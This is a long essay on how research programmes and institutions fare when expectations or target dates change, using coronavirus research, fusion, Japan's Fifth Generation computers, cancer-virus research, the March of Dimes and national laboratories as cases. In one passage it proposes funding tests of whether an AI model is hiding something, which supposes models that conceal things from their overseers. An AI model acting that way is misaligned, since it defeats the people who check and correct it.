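- After another coronavirus disease, MERS, appeared in 2012, scientists at the NIH and several universities learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used the technique. Moderna and the NIH gave the first trial dose about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.
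- Pfizer's chemists had designed a drug against SARS and shelved it when the disease disappeared. In 2020 their successors used it as a starting point for Paxlovid.
- The Houston team adapted its vaccine to the new virus. India authorised the result, Corbevax, in December 2021.

The research question persisted. The methods and results lasted best, including results from projects that had ended, because people had published them or kept the compounds. The last step between the laboratory and the patient lapsed. Corbevax arrived about a year after the first COVID vaccines, and a safety trial of its predecessor might have shortened that gap. The trial could not have produced a finished COVID vaccine, since the virus was different. Stopping therefore probably delayed one cheap vaccine by months, and the harm was perhaps greater in poor countries that had to wait for the expensive ones.

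The case for a small continuing programme is stronger than the case that funding should never have fallen. The spike technique came from a small number of scientists who were still working on coronaviruses when most of the world had forgotten them. A government that had ended the field in 2005 and tried to restart it in January 2020 could have bought equipment in weeks but would have needed years to train people to use it. These examples favour work that succeeded, though. Other SARS projects spent money and contributed nothing in 2020, and nobody could have identified all of them in advance.

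If AGI seemed much further away than before, a funder could keep a few teams working on general methods, such as tests of whether a model is hiding something, while making large cuts elsewhere. Before closing a project tied to a particular system, the funder could pay for the last inexpensive experiment and for publishing the results and code. The Houston vaccine project was at that point in 2016, with the batch made and the team still together.

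## Government research programmes with a target year

Coronavirus research lost its funding when people stopped expecting another outbreak. Governments have also spent billions because someone promised a result by a certain year. Such a promise can change what researchers do long before anyone knows whether it will be kept.

The *sociology of expectations* studies how promises about a technology shape the work on it. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described the process in his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*. Engineers promise that a new technology will solve some problem. Funders who believe them pay for the work and protect it for a while from demands for profit. The engineers now owe a result, so they choose tasks to fit the promise. Encouraging progress then supports a new promise and another budget.

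Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a collection of this research, which repeatedly observes that people working in the laboratory often have more doubts than those who fund or promote the work. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology has shown any practical value, when investors have little else to base their decisions on.

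Some promises come true partly because people act on them. Chip companies expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and each worked to keep that pace partly because it assumed its rivals would. This theory is hard to test because it fits both successes and failures. A more useful question is whether a target date pushed a programme into choices that informed people thought premature at the time. Three government programmes provide evidence on this, though none concerns AI safety.

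### Fusion power by 2000

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees, which turns it into a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles. Most designs hold the plasma in place with magnets. The United States has funded this research since 1951.

In September 1980 Congress passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which set a goal of operating an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration power plant around 2000. Congress justified the haste by citing an "impending worldwide shortage" of conventional fuels. It also declared that lack of money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress, and said the budget would need to double within seven years, but it left the funding to later annual budgets. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious,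 according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

The programme's annual budget had already peaked in 1977, at $815 million in year-2000 dollars, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for Congress. It did not return to that level in the twenty years after the Act. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and the shortage no longer seemed imminent. In 1988 the programme received $335 million, less than half of the $788 million planned for that year under the Act.

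The Department of Energy gave up the plan long before 2000. In April 1983, Congress's auditors reported that the department no longer intended to build either machine (GAO's *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act*). It planned to build a single intermediate reactor instead, after which industry would take over. Industry representatives replied that they wouldn't commit much money until someone had built a working prototype. The target lasted about two and a half years, longer than OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a four-year target.

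#### How the date moved

The official dates for fusion that Rowberg collected moved much less regularly than they would have if fusion were always thirty years away, as in the running joke. The last row of the table comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap*, published in June 2026.

| Year | What officials said | Approximate wait |
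|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Demonstration plant in the late 1990s | 25 years |
| 1976 | Demonstration plant in 2005–2010 | 29–34 years |
| 1980 | Demonstration plant around 2000 | 20 years |
| 1984 | Practical power in 40–50 years | 40–50 years |
| 1990 | Commercial power by 2025 | 35 years |
| 2000 | No official date | none given |
| 2026 | Pilot plants and commercial power in the mid-2030s | 10 years |

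These rows describe somewhat different achievements, so the waits are only roughly comparable. The dates also depended on funding. In 1976, officials had a plan for a plant in the late 1990s, but the administration chose a slower and cheaper one. A congressional committee called the resulting delay "unacceptable" and told officials to aim for the late 1990s anyway. Three years later, the department estimated that a plant would cost $12.1 billion if it opened in 1995 and $11.9 billion if it opened in 2000, but the faster plan needed over $1 billion a year at its peak, compared with $700 million for the slower one. Congress voted for the 2000 date but did not fund it.

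Rowberg thinks a demonstration plant might have been running on time if the money had come. The record of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton gives reason to doubt this. The reactor was the programme's flagship, and a *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped magnetic device. It was built, for $314 million, and the department expected it to reach breakeven in 1986, meaning that it would produce as much fusion power as went into heating the plasma. In 1994 it produced a record 10.7 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the heating power. It closed in 1997 without reaching breakeven. A lack of money may explain some of the delay, but researchers had also underestimated how badly a plasma leaks heat when they heat it more strongly.

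#### What the programme stopped doing

The Act required the department to develop several designs so that it could choose the best for each new machine. With less money, the department protected the tokamak. Its main alternative was the *mirror*, a long tube with strong magnets at each end, and by 1982 mirrors had fallen at least three years behind. GAO warned that the department might be committing itself to the tokamak before it had properly assessed the alternatives. In 1986 the department finished a large $372 million mirror machine in California and shut it down without running the experiments.

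To save money, the department also stopped building a facility to test which wall materials could survive the intense neutron bombardment in a fusion reactor. The official in charge of energy research estimated that the facility could have produced the necessary data in three to five years, while the smaller machine already available would take 500 to 2,000 years. The cut did little immediate harm, since nobody was about to build a reactor. Work with a long lead time is easy to cut because the harm isn't immediate, but the department's 2026 roadmap still lists gaps in fusion materials among the main problems to solve.

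#### From an energy programme to a science programme

In 1995 Congress cut the next year's fusion budget by about a third and ordered a restructuring. (Rowberg puts the cut at 40%, but his table shows a fall from $373 million to $244 million.) A subcommittee chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained of a "40-year, $14 billion" programme that ignored budget realities, according to AIP's *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996). His total is about right after adjusting for inflation, though Congress had appropriated about $8 billion in unadjusted dollars.

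The Department of Energy's *Strategic plan for the restructured US fusion energy sciences program* blamed low funding for a "premature narrowing" to the tokamak and acknowledged that no immediate need was driving the schedule any more. The new programme, renamed from Magnetic Fusion Energy to Fusion Energy Sciences, would study plasma and fusion science and take part in international work. For some years it had no target date for commercial power. This was only partial goal succession, because Congress continued to describe practical energy as the ultimate aim.

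The restructuring gave researchers a reason to reconsider neglected designs. It also left them with a programme that could continue indefinitely at a modest size but couldn't afford the large machines it needed to reach its goal. Rowberg identified this problem in 2000 and called the arrangement unstable.

#### The dates promised now

Private companies now make the boldest promises. In *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has set 2027 as its target for producing more energy than its reaction consumes, and that Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from a fusion plant in 2028. Pacific Fusion promises a demonstration by 2030 and commercial plants by the mid-2030s. Type One Energy received the first US licence for a fusion power plant in September 2026 and hopes to open the plant near Knoxville by 2034, according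 to WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation’s first license* (2026).

ITER, the large international reactor in France, has a much later schedule. Its planners first expected experiments to begin in 2020, but now expect plasma operation in 2034 and energy-producing reactions in 2039. The machine isn't designed to generate electricity.

Some of the company dates already look uncertain. Neuhauser's *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reported in September that Helion was quietly hedging about when it would deliver. But the US government plans to invest $175 million in the company, which aims to open its plant in 2028, according to Realtid's Swedish report *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*.

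The competition for money fits van Lente's account well. Fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, quotes insiders who say this competition encourages companies to make overly optimistic claims. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than the installation uses. ITER's chief scientist says a fusion plant will "never" connect to the grid within the next five to ten years.

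Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, argues that people shouldn't assume progress will be as slow as in the past, because computing, AI and materials have all improved (IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s*). He has a point, since better tools can make past delays a poor guide to future progress. But he is also raising money, and in September he predicted that fusion would reach the grid in the early 2030s, not this decade.

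The government has again published a date without guaranteeing the money. The Department of Energy says its fusion roadmap depends on future budgets and does not commit the department to any particular level of funding. Marshall (2026), in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, noted that the administration was proposing at the same time to cut about $40 million from fusion, or about 5% of the 2026 budget of $806 million. Private investors could replace that money this time, but they may leave as quickly as Congress did if the dates slip.

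### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which was supposed to produce a new type of computer for the 1990s. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips, and the fifth was meant to reason with knowledge. The government paid for most of the programme, which ran for its planned decade.

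The early plans included computers that could hold a conversation, interpret pictures and translate between languages with about 90% accuracy. The hardware would perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences, or small steps of reasoning from a rule, per second. Existing machines performed perhaps 100,000.

The ministry wanted quick results for commercial reasons. Japanese companies had become good at making computers compatible with those of IBM, the dominant American company, but they were still following its designs. The ministry hoped a ten-year project would let them lead. It set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, known as ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, and staffed it with young researchers on loan from the major electronics companies. It had also hoped the companies would share the cost, but they declined. The government had spent about ¥54 billion by 1992, or a little over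 $400 million at that year's exchange rate.

#### The commitment to logic

Fuchi's team chose its central method, *logic programming*, before the project began. In this method, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, the computer can deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent.

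The team believed logic programming could connect two ambitious aims, because it seemed a natural way to represent knowledge and might also let hundreds of processors work on different steps at once. They therefore designed a programming language first, then built hardware to run it and applications written in it. Sharing one language helped temporary staff from rival companies work together, and the project couldn't have built complete machines for several languages in ten years.

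The commitment caused more problems as the project went on. Prolog, the popular logic language of the time, can try one possible answer, back up if it fails and try another. Coordinating this kind of search across hundreds of processors is difficult, so the team designed a new language, KL1, in which a processor commits to one alternative and doesn't go back. KL1 was good at running programs in parallel, but programmers lost some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI. Meanwhile, ordinary processors became faster and cheaper every year, so companies had little reason to buy a special machine with its own language.

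The project had three stages so that its leaders could review and revise the plan. They used the reviews mostly to drop or move applications, including much of the work on natural language and human-machine interfaces. They kept the commitment to logic, which the schedule encouraged because replacing the programming language would have meant rebuilding almost everything else.

#### Rivals abroad

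The Japanese promise probably brought in more money abroad than at home. In 1983 the book *The Fifth Generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, and it spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade, according to the history *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). American companies had also formed a research consortium, MCC. Britain started the Alvey programme, with about £350 million from government and industry, and the European Community started ESPRIT.

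These programmes had other causes, including the arms race and worries about Japanese exports in general, but the officials who argued for them regularly cited Japan's plan. A promise can therefore create obligations for people who never made it, as it did when DARPA had to promise intelligent machines once American officials had repeated that Japan would have them within ten years.

#### The results in 1992

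By the final conference in 1992, the team had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and an operating system to run them. The machines reached the lower end of the speed target. In a narrow technical sense, the project had delivered much of what its engineers set out to build.

Outside observers judged Japan's Fifth Generation project against its early talk of machines that could converse and translate. An American panel led by Feigenbaum concluded in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Japan* (1993) that ICOT had succeeded in parallel computing for logic but had done little to advance AI. Feigenbaum had helped raise the alarm about the project a decade earlier, so he had no obvious reason to play down what it achieved.

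The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. After 1992 a smaller follow-on project produced KLIC, which translated KL1 programs into C, a standard programming language, so that researchers could run them on ordinary computers instead of the machine KL1 had been made for. One of the project's theorem provers, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, had also helped settle some open problems in algebra. Japan's computer industry hadn't wanted these results, though they were good.

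ICOT closed in 1995. Most of its researchers had already returned, as planned, to the companies that had lent them, while Fuchi and several others became professors. Kazunori Ueda, who had created the basis of KL1, continued to design related languages at Waseda University. The project trained a generation of researchers, but few of them kept working on logic machines.

### The search for human cancer viruses

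There was less agreement about the American cancer virus programme's target date, and more confidence in its method than the evidence justified. By the early 1960s researchers had found viruses that caused leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, in mice and other animals. The polio vaccine had recently shown that vaccination could control a viral disease. If a virus also caused leukaemia in children, a vaccine might prevent it.

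In 1964 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute an extra $10 million to start the Special Virus Leukemia Program, which later expanded to cover other cancers. Cancer viruses soon became the institute's second-best-funded research area. The institute was preparing to produce a leukaemia vaccine before anyone had shown that a human leukaemia virus existed. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler describes the programme's origins in *Managing the Future* (2014) and the whole search for cancer viruses in *A Contagious Cause* (2019).

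#### Planning a discovery

The institute's managers borrowed their methods from Cold War weapons projects. They charted the steps from identifying a virus to testing a vaccine, and tried to start later steps while earlier ones were still uncertain. They also paid for much of the work through contracts, in which the institute decided what it needed and hired someone to supply it. Under an ordinary research grant, a scientist proposes the question and other scientists judge it.

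A plan like this makes sense for a vaccine if people already know the virus. Manufacturers can build a factory during the trials and save a year or two if the vaccine works. But if nobody has found the virus, speeding up the later steps saves no time. Suppose the institute thinks there is a 30% chance that a common human leukaemia virus exists, and spends $100 million on vaccine facilities before looking. It has a 70% chance of having prepared for a vaccine that nobody can make. It might still be right to take that risk, since thousands of children were dying, but it should spend heavily on improving the 30% estimate first. (These figures are invented.)

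The campaign for a cure by a set year came later, from outside the laboratory. In December 1969 a committee organised by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and suggesting he do so by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. The following year Congress adopted a resolution naming the same date. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed in December 1971, set no deadline for a cure, but it authorised about $1.6 billion over three years and gave the institute's director more independence. The virus programme grew to roughly $50 million a year.

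#### The criticism in 1974

Many biologists objected to putting a search for unknown causes on a schedule. In 1974 a review committee chaired by Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, reported that the institute had begun a tightly directed programme before researchers knew enough to direct it. The committee also found that a small group had too much control over the contracts, and that some of the people overseeing contracts were benefiting from them. It called for outside scientists to review the work and for more of it to be open to competition.

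Defenders of the contracts could point to the supplies, which the contractors produced well. Individual scientists rarely win grants to grow large quantities of purified virus or breed thousands of standard laboratory animals, but hundreds of laboratories may need them. The committee's criticism applied much more strongly to using contracts to decide which scientific ideas were correct.

The pressure to find a human virus also encouraged false alarms, and sceptics joked about human "rumor viruses". In 1975 Robert Gallo's group at the institute reported a promising virus from the cells of a leukaemia patient, but it turned out to be contamination with monkey and ape viruses.

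In 1976, the United States had neither a cure for cancer nor a leukaemia vaccine, and its cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. The National Cancer Institute survived easily, with a much larger budget than before the National Cancer Act. The virus programme lost support and ended by about 1980.

#### What other researchers did with it

In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that lets some viruses, called *retroviruses*, copy their genes into the DNA of a cell. The programme's contractors produced large amounts of the enzyme, and molecular biologists used it to copy genes from many kinds of organisms.

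Its support also contributed to a discovery that changed the theory behind the search for a cancer-causing infection. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from the normal DNA of birds. Later work showed that people have similar genes, which can mutate and cause cancer without a virus.

In 1980, after the programme had ended, Gallo's group reported HTLV-1, a human retrovirus that causes a rare leukaemia in adults. The group grew infected blood cells using a growth factor it had discovered in 1976. In 1983, researchers in Paris looking for the cause of AIDS detected a new retrovirus, now called HIV, by testing for reverse transcriptase. Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, who led much of that work, had trained for a year at the National Cancer Institute in the 1970s. Scientists identified HIV within about two years of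 the first reports of AIDS, which would have been very difficult with what they knew in 1964.

The broad idea behind the programme was also partly correct. Scheffler notes that infections are now thought to cause nearly one in six cancers. Vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus prevent many of them, but those vaccines came mainly from other research. The programme had given less attention to the families these two viruses belong to than to retroviruses.

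### Whether the early choice did more harm than the date

The five parts of durability survived very differently in the three programmes.

| | Fusion | Fifth Generation | Cancer viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Still open, with more money than ever | Still studied, mostly by other methods | Partly answered |
| Methods | Tokamaks lasted, and the big mirror machine never ran its experiments | The language moved to ordinary computers, and the special machines did not last | Enzymes and cell culture came into general use |
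| Results | Published, but with a large gap in materials | Published, with free software | Used widely in genetics and AIDS research |
| Organisation | Continued with less money and a new mission | Closed in 1995 | Programme closed, institute grew |
| People | Some stayed, but nobody seems to have counted them | Mostly returned to their companies | Many moved to cancer genes, and some to HIV |

In Japan, the early choice of a specialised language and machines did more harm than the target date, because it made the results hard to use. The project ended roughly on schedule, and 1992 could have been a good time to finish a computer that people wanted. In the cancer programme, the managers' assumption that they would find a human leukaemia virus likewise misdirected more money than the 1976 date, which campaigners added five years after the programme began.

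The fusion case is less clear. The department narrowed its options because it was trying to keep a schedule with too little money, so the effects of the commitment and the date are hard to separate. In 1983, GAO wrote that the department could either delay its milestones until the alternatives caught up or proceed with the tokamak. A programme with no deadline could have waited more easily. But it might also have received less money, and Congress had already pressed officials in the early 1960s to choose among five designs just to save money.

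The moving dates also hurt fusion research. Rowberg sees the realisation that a plant was several decades away as a turning point, after which Congress stopped naming dates and began to reduce its support. An honest estimate of forty years in 1980 might have prevented some of that disappointment, but Congress might then not have passed the Act.

Committing to one method can be the right choice, because a team that keeps every option open may finish none of them. Commitment does most harm when the people who can tell that a method is failing can't change it without admitting that the whole programme will be late. Japan's staged reviews might have worked better if an outside group had checked at each one whether ordinary computers had overtaken the special machines, and if money had been reserved for switching. The fusion programme could have protected its materials work with a separate budget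 that couldn't be spent on the flagship reactor.

These cases don't fully support the simple account that promises bring in money, either. In fusion, the boldest promise came after spending had peaked, and it didn't restore the funding. The oil crisis had done more to raise the budget than any forecast of success. Promising a technology by a certain year seems to attract funding only while the audience has a separate reason to want it by then.

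### Whether by-products justify a failed programme

Supporters of all three programmes have pointed to useful results that weren't the original goal. Critics suspect the supporters of choosing a new target after the first was missed. The best way to tell is to check when supporters began citing those results.

As early as 1964, long before the Act, a congressional committee said that the new field of plasma physics helped justify the investment in fusion. Rowberg found that in the 1970s, when budgets were growing fast, Congress focused almost entirely on energy. In 1986, Congress again praised the programme's by-products, including a generation of trained scientists and engineers. These benefits were real throughout, but people mentioned them mostly when fusion power looked distant. Brown and Michael study how people revisit past expectations for present purposes, and this may be a good example.

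The larger problem is working out what would have happened without the programme. Suppose one costs $500 million and produces a laboratory tool that saves other researchers $40 million a year. If somebody else would have invented the tool five years later, only five years of savings, or $200 million, are due to the programme. If nobody else would have invented it for twenty years, the figure is $800 million. The tool's usefulness alone therefore can't show whether the programme was worth the money. A fair comparison would also include what the $500 million would have produced if the funder had spent it directly on laboratory tools.

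By this standard, the cancer programme has the best case. Its contractors made supplies that many laboratories used immediately, and within a few years the appearance of AIDS, which nobody could have counted on, made knowledge of retroviruses urgent. But Temin had been studying how such viruses copy themselves since before the programme began, and he and Baltimore would probably have discovered reverse transcriptase without a national plan for a vaccine. The programme deserves more credit for making the enzyme widely available than for its discovery.

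The case for the Fifth Generation is weaker. Few people used its software, although the training it gave engineers may have been valuable to the companies they returned to. Some people also credit it with the results of the programmes it provoked abroad. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, for example, funded early self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, including one steered by a small neural network. But the Pentagon wanted robot vehicles for its own reasons and might well have paid for them without a Japanese rival.

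Fusion's most famous recent success came from outside the programme with the target year. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to get more energy from a fusion reaction than the lasers delivered to the fuel, though the whole facility used far more. The government built the facility mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. Supporters of fusion power can reasonably count the result as progress, but it can't justify what the government spent on tokamaks, because it came from weapons research.

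A funder could make these claims easier to judge by listing at the start the tools, data and skills that should be useful even if the main goal fails, and paying for them separately. The National Cancer Institute could have done this in 1964 with its purified viruses and laboratory animals. But nobody could have listed cancer genes, the most important by-product, in advance, so a funder that paid only for predictable by-products would have missed them.

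## Laboratories and charities that outlived their first purpose

American fusion laboratories stayed open after Congress's target year passed, and the National Cancer Institute grew after its virus programme closed. Many organisations outlast the job they were founded to do. Sociologists distinguish two ways this happens.

The first is *goal succession*, the adoption of a new purpose. Peter Blau described it in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), where officials who had met one objective tended to look for a more ambitious one. The second is *goal displacement*, in which people come to treat a means as the end. Robert Merton's example, from 1940, was the official who follows a rule so faithfully that he defeats its purpose. In the extreme form, people keep an organisation going for its own sake.

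The Townsend movement is an extreme example of an organization that outlived its first purpose. In the 1930s it campaigned for the US government to pay $200 a month to retired people over 60. After Congress created Social Security, the movement lost most of its members. Sheldon Messinger reported in *Organizational Transformation* (1955) that its leaders had turned to selling products such as vitamins to raise money, while the local clubs increasingly met for social evenings.

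The two can look alike from outside, since both leave an old name attached to new activities. One test is whether anyone outside the organisation would miss the new work. Another is whether the leaders would hand over the money to a rival that could do the work better, as they would if the purpose came first. Leaders rarely face that choice in public, so most real cases are arguable.

### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

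President Franklin Roosevelt, who was disabled by polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Most people knew it by its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, which collected small gifts from millions of donors. By 1954 it was taking in nearly half of all American donations to health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were bigger threats than polio. Its income evidently depended more on its skill at raising money than on how great a threat polio was.

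The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's research and for the trial of his vaccine. On April 12, 1955, scientists announced that the vaccine worked. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 that year to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

That year the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation. A 1958 review, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Volunteers*, describes the book as chiefly about the local organisations and their unpaid workers. The book raised the question of what happens to what Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* calls the "energy and devotion of volunteers" once they have done their job. Sills expected the foundation to find a new goal, and he wrote before it had announced one. This makes his explanation more convincing than one put together afterwards.

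One of his reasons was that the foundation's 3,000 or so local chapters were branches of a national body, rather than independent members of a federation as in some other charities. Headquarters could therefore change the programme without first persuading each chapter. Another reason was the volunteers' motives. Some had had polio or had nursed a relative with it, but others had joined because they thought a good citizen should, or because they liked joining things. They valued the foundation as a way for ordinary people to attack a disease, and they could still value it for that after any particular disease was gone.

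The work also transferred well. Volunteers can collect dimes for almost any sick child, and staff who know how to choose virologists can learn to choose geneticists. Because the foundation had millions of donors, no single person could end it by deciding that polio was finished.

The foundation took three years to choose a new goal, and the choice was not obvious. In an oral history published by Columbia University, Mary Lasker, the philanthropist behind the later campaign to cure cancer, recalled that the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, spoke of turning to mental health on the day the vaccine was announced. In 1958 he chose arthritis and birth defects instead. *Toward Greater Victories*, a Utah newspaper article from the time, reported that he wanted an organisation flexible enough to take on new health problems, and that the foundation would keep caring for polio patients as long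 as they needed it.

The foundation kept only one of its two new goals. In the 1960s it dropped arthritis, which already had its own national charity, and continued its work on birth defects, which had no comparable organization behind them. It had hired Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard test of a newborn's condition, to run that work in 1959. The foundation now concentrates on the health of mothers and babies, according to VCU Libraries.

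Researchers had largely answered the original question, so it did not need to last. But O'Connor had a good reason to continue, because a network of trained volunteers takes many years to build and would have been very hard to reassemble. A cynic could say that a president who names a new disease on the day he defeats the old one has already decided to keep his organization going and only wants an excuse, and there is probably some truth in this too.

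### Laboratories that changed from within

National laboratories rarely have such a clear ending. Hallonsten and Heinze (2016), in *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission*, asked why the United States and Germany had never closed one. They compared 10 civilian laboratories under the US Department of Energy with 17 research centres in Germany's Helmholtz Association. Governments founded the earliest for nuclear research, and many of the later ones to build and run a particular machine. By the time of the study, the laboratories also worked on climate, materials, biotechnology and computing.

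Money explains little of this. American budgets shrank in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, but no laboratories closed. When budgets grew again in the 1980s, the government founded only one new laboratory and spent most of the increase on existing ones. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, German officials declared that several nuclear centres had outlived their purpose, but made them cut staff and spending rather than close.

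Hallonsten and Heinze classify what happened inside the laboratories by whether anyone built up new research capacity and whether anyone kept using the old capacity, perhaps for something else. This gives four processes.

| Process | New capacity? | Old capacity still in use? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Yes | Yes | Adding X-ray instruments to a machine that particle physicists still use |
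| Conversion | No | Yes | Turning an old accelerator into the first stage of a larger one |
| Displacement | Yes | No | Replacing one field of research with another |
| Dismantling | No | No | Shutting a machine down and putting nothing in its place |

Their "displacement" is about equipment and research fields, and has nothing to do with goal displacement.

#### From particles to X-rays

Two laboratories went through all four processes. DESY, in Hamburg, opened in 1959, and SLAC, in California, a few years later. Each had one accelerator for studying subatomic particles, and each could have closed once physicists had learned what they could from it.

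About ten years after their founding, both laboratories started to build storage rings, in which particles circulate for hours. Electrons give off X-rays, called synchrotron radiation, when they travel round a bend. This radiation was a nuisance to particle physicists because it drained energy from the beam, but chemists and biologists could use the bright X-rays to work out how the atoms in a protein are arranged.

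From 1974, X-ray researchers at DESY's ring DORIS worked in "parasitic mode", using whatever radiation came off while particle physicists ran the machine for their own purposes. Others began working the same way at SLAC's ring, SPEAR, within a few years of its construction. In both cases, the new use was layered on the old one. By the early 1990s, both laboratories had stopped doing particle physics on these rings and adapted them fully to X-ray work.

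Other machines were repurposed more than once. DESY began building PETRA, a larger ring, in 1975 for particle physics. In 1986 engineers converted it to feed particles into HERA, an even larger ring. After HERA closed in 2007, they rebuilt PETRA as an X-ray source, and it worked well enough that DESY could switch off DORIS in 2012. SLAC reused its original straight accelerator several times. Since 2009, one third of it has driven an X-ray laser whose extremely short flashes are used to study matter.

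Neither laboratory now runs a particle physics machine. Some particle physicists stayed to analyse data from the last machines, but Hallonsten and Heinze suspect that the field will eventually disappear from both places. Several Nobel Prizes in Chemistry since 1997 depended on X-ray experiments at laboratories like these, including the 2009 prize for mapping the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

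X-ray researchers came to SPEAR as guests when its particle physics was at its best. In 1974, physicists there helped discover the J/psi particle, one of the most important findings of the decade. The X-ray work took over the ring almost twenty years later. If SLAC had waited until its first purpose was failing, it would have had to attract users, build instruments and defend its budget all at once. The formal organisation changed last. SLAC made its X-ray laboratory a full division only in the 1990s, and DESY did the same with its own in the 2000s.

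#### Whether survival was the real aim

David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, led a review of the federal laboratories under the Reagan administration and alarmed their directors by saying, "Preservation of the laboratory is not a mission." None of them closed. They may all have found new missions, or the government may have been willing to preserve laboratories that had none.

There is evidence for both. At DESY and SLAC, the new users were outside scientists who wanted the X-rays, and the results were excellent. But Hallonsten and Heinze also report that several other laboratories added projects without changing their identity, partly to keep things as they were. In *Institutional persistence and the material transformation of the US national labs*, Westfall (2012) studied the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and found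 that the laboratories' need to adapt and underlying wish to persist consistently influenced science policy. The wish to survive can therefore produce a very good machine. Under a strict reading of goal displacement that motive is wrong, but it makes little difference to the people who use the X-rays.

### The laboratories that are missing from the list

Hallonsten and Heinze give one exception, the Superconducting Super Collider. It was to be the world's most powerful accelerator, in an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and crews had dug roughly a quarter of the tunnel. By then the estimated cost had more than doubled, the Cold War was over, and Congress wanted to cut the deficit.

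The Super Collider was also a new site. It had staff, but no running machine, no older ring to convert and no chemists waiting to use X-rays. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already had a working organisation and a tunnel. It replaced the accelerator in that tunnel with the Large Hadron Collider and found the Higgs boson in 2012. Finding the Higgs had been one of the main reasons for building the Super Collider, so work on that question continued at another laboratory after the American project ended.

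Apart from that case, none of the laboratories had closed by 2015, when the 27 had existed for roughly 1,250 years in total. If each had faced an independent 1-in-400 chance of closing every year, the chance of seeing no closures would be only about 4%, so the true risk would seem to be lower. But the laboratories are not independent, because two governments pay for nearly all of them, and a single decision in Washington or Berlin could close several.

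The list of survivors also makes the system look better than a list of everything governments had started would. It includes only laboratories that belonged to the two systems at the time of the study. Germany's national research centre for computer science had belonged too, but it merged into a different organisation, the Fraunhofer Society, in 2001. Two American university accelerators from the same era, one near Harvard and one at Princeton, shut down in the early 1970s, and neither was a national laboratory.

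The largest omission is East Germany's Academy of Sciences, which employed more than 20,000 people in dozens of institutes and lost them all at the end of 1991, after reunification. Some institutes reappeared in new forms, including three in Berlin that became the core of a Helmholtz centre for molecular medicine. The academy's large buildings and state budget did not protect it once the state was gone.

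Hallonsten and Heinze partly recognize this problem and call for research on "failed" laboratories, because a group with no failures can't show which conditions matter. They mention DESY's and SLAC's leaders, individual scientists who promoted the new work, nearby universities and loyal government sponsors, but don't claim to have explained why the two laboratories changed. Any of these factors might also have been present at a laboratory that closed. In their earlier paper, *Institutional persistence through gradual organizational adaptation* (2012), they are a little more careful and say that "most" of these laboratories remained in operation.

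### Weapons laboratories without weapons tests

The comparison also leaves out seven American laboratories that do secret work. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, these three had lost their main rival and their main way of proving that a weapon worked.

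*Repairing credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, examines what happened next. Sims and Henke interviewed 13 people and analysed documents from the laboratories and the government. That is a small number of people for such large institutions, so much of the argument has to rest on the documents. Sims also worked at Los Alamos, which helped him understand the laboratory but connected him to one side.

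They describe the laboratories' response as *repair*, of three kinds:

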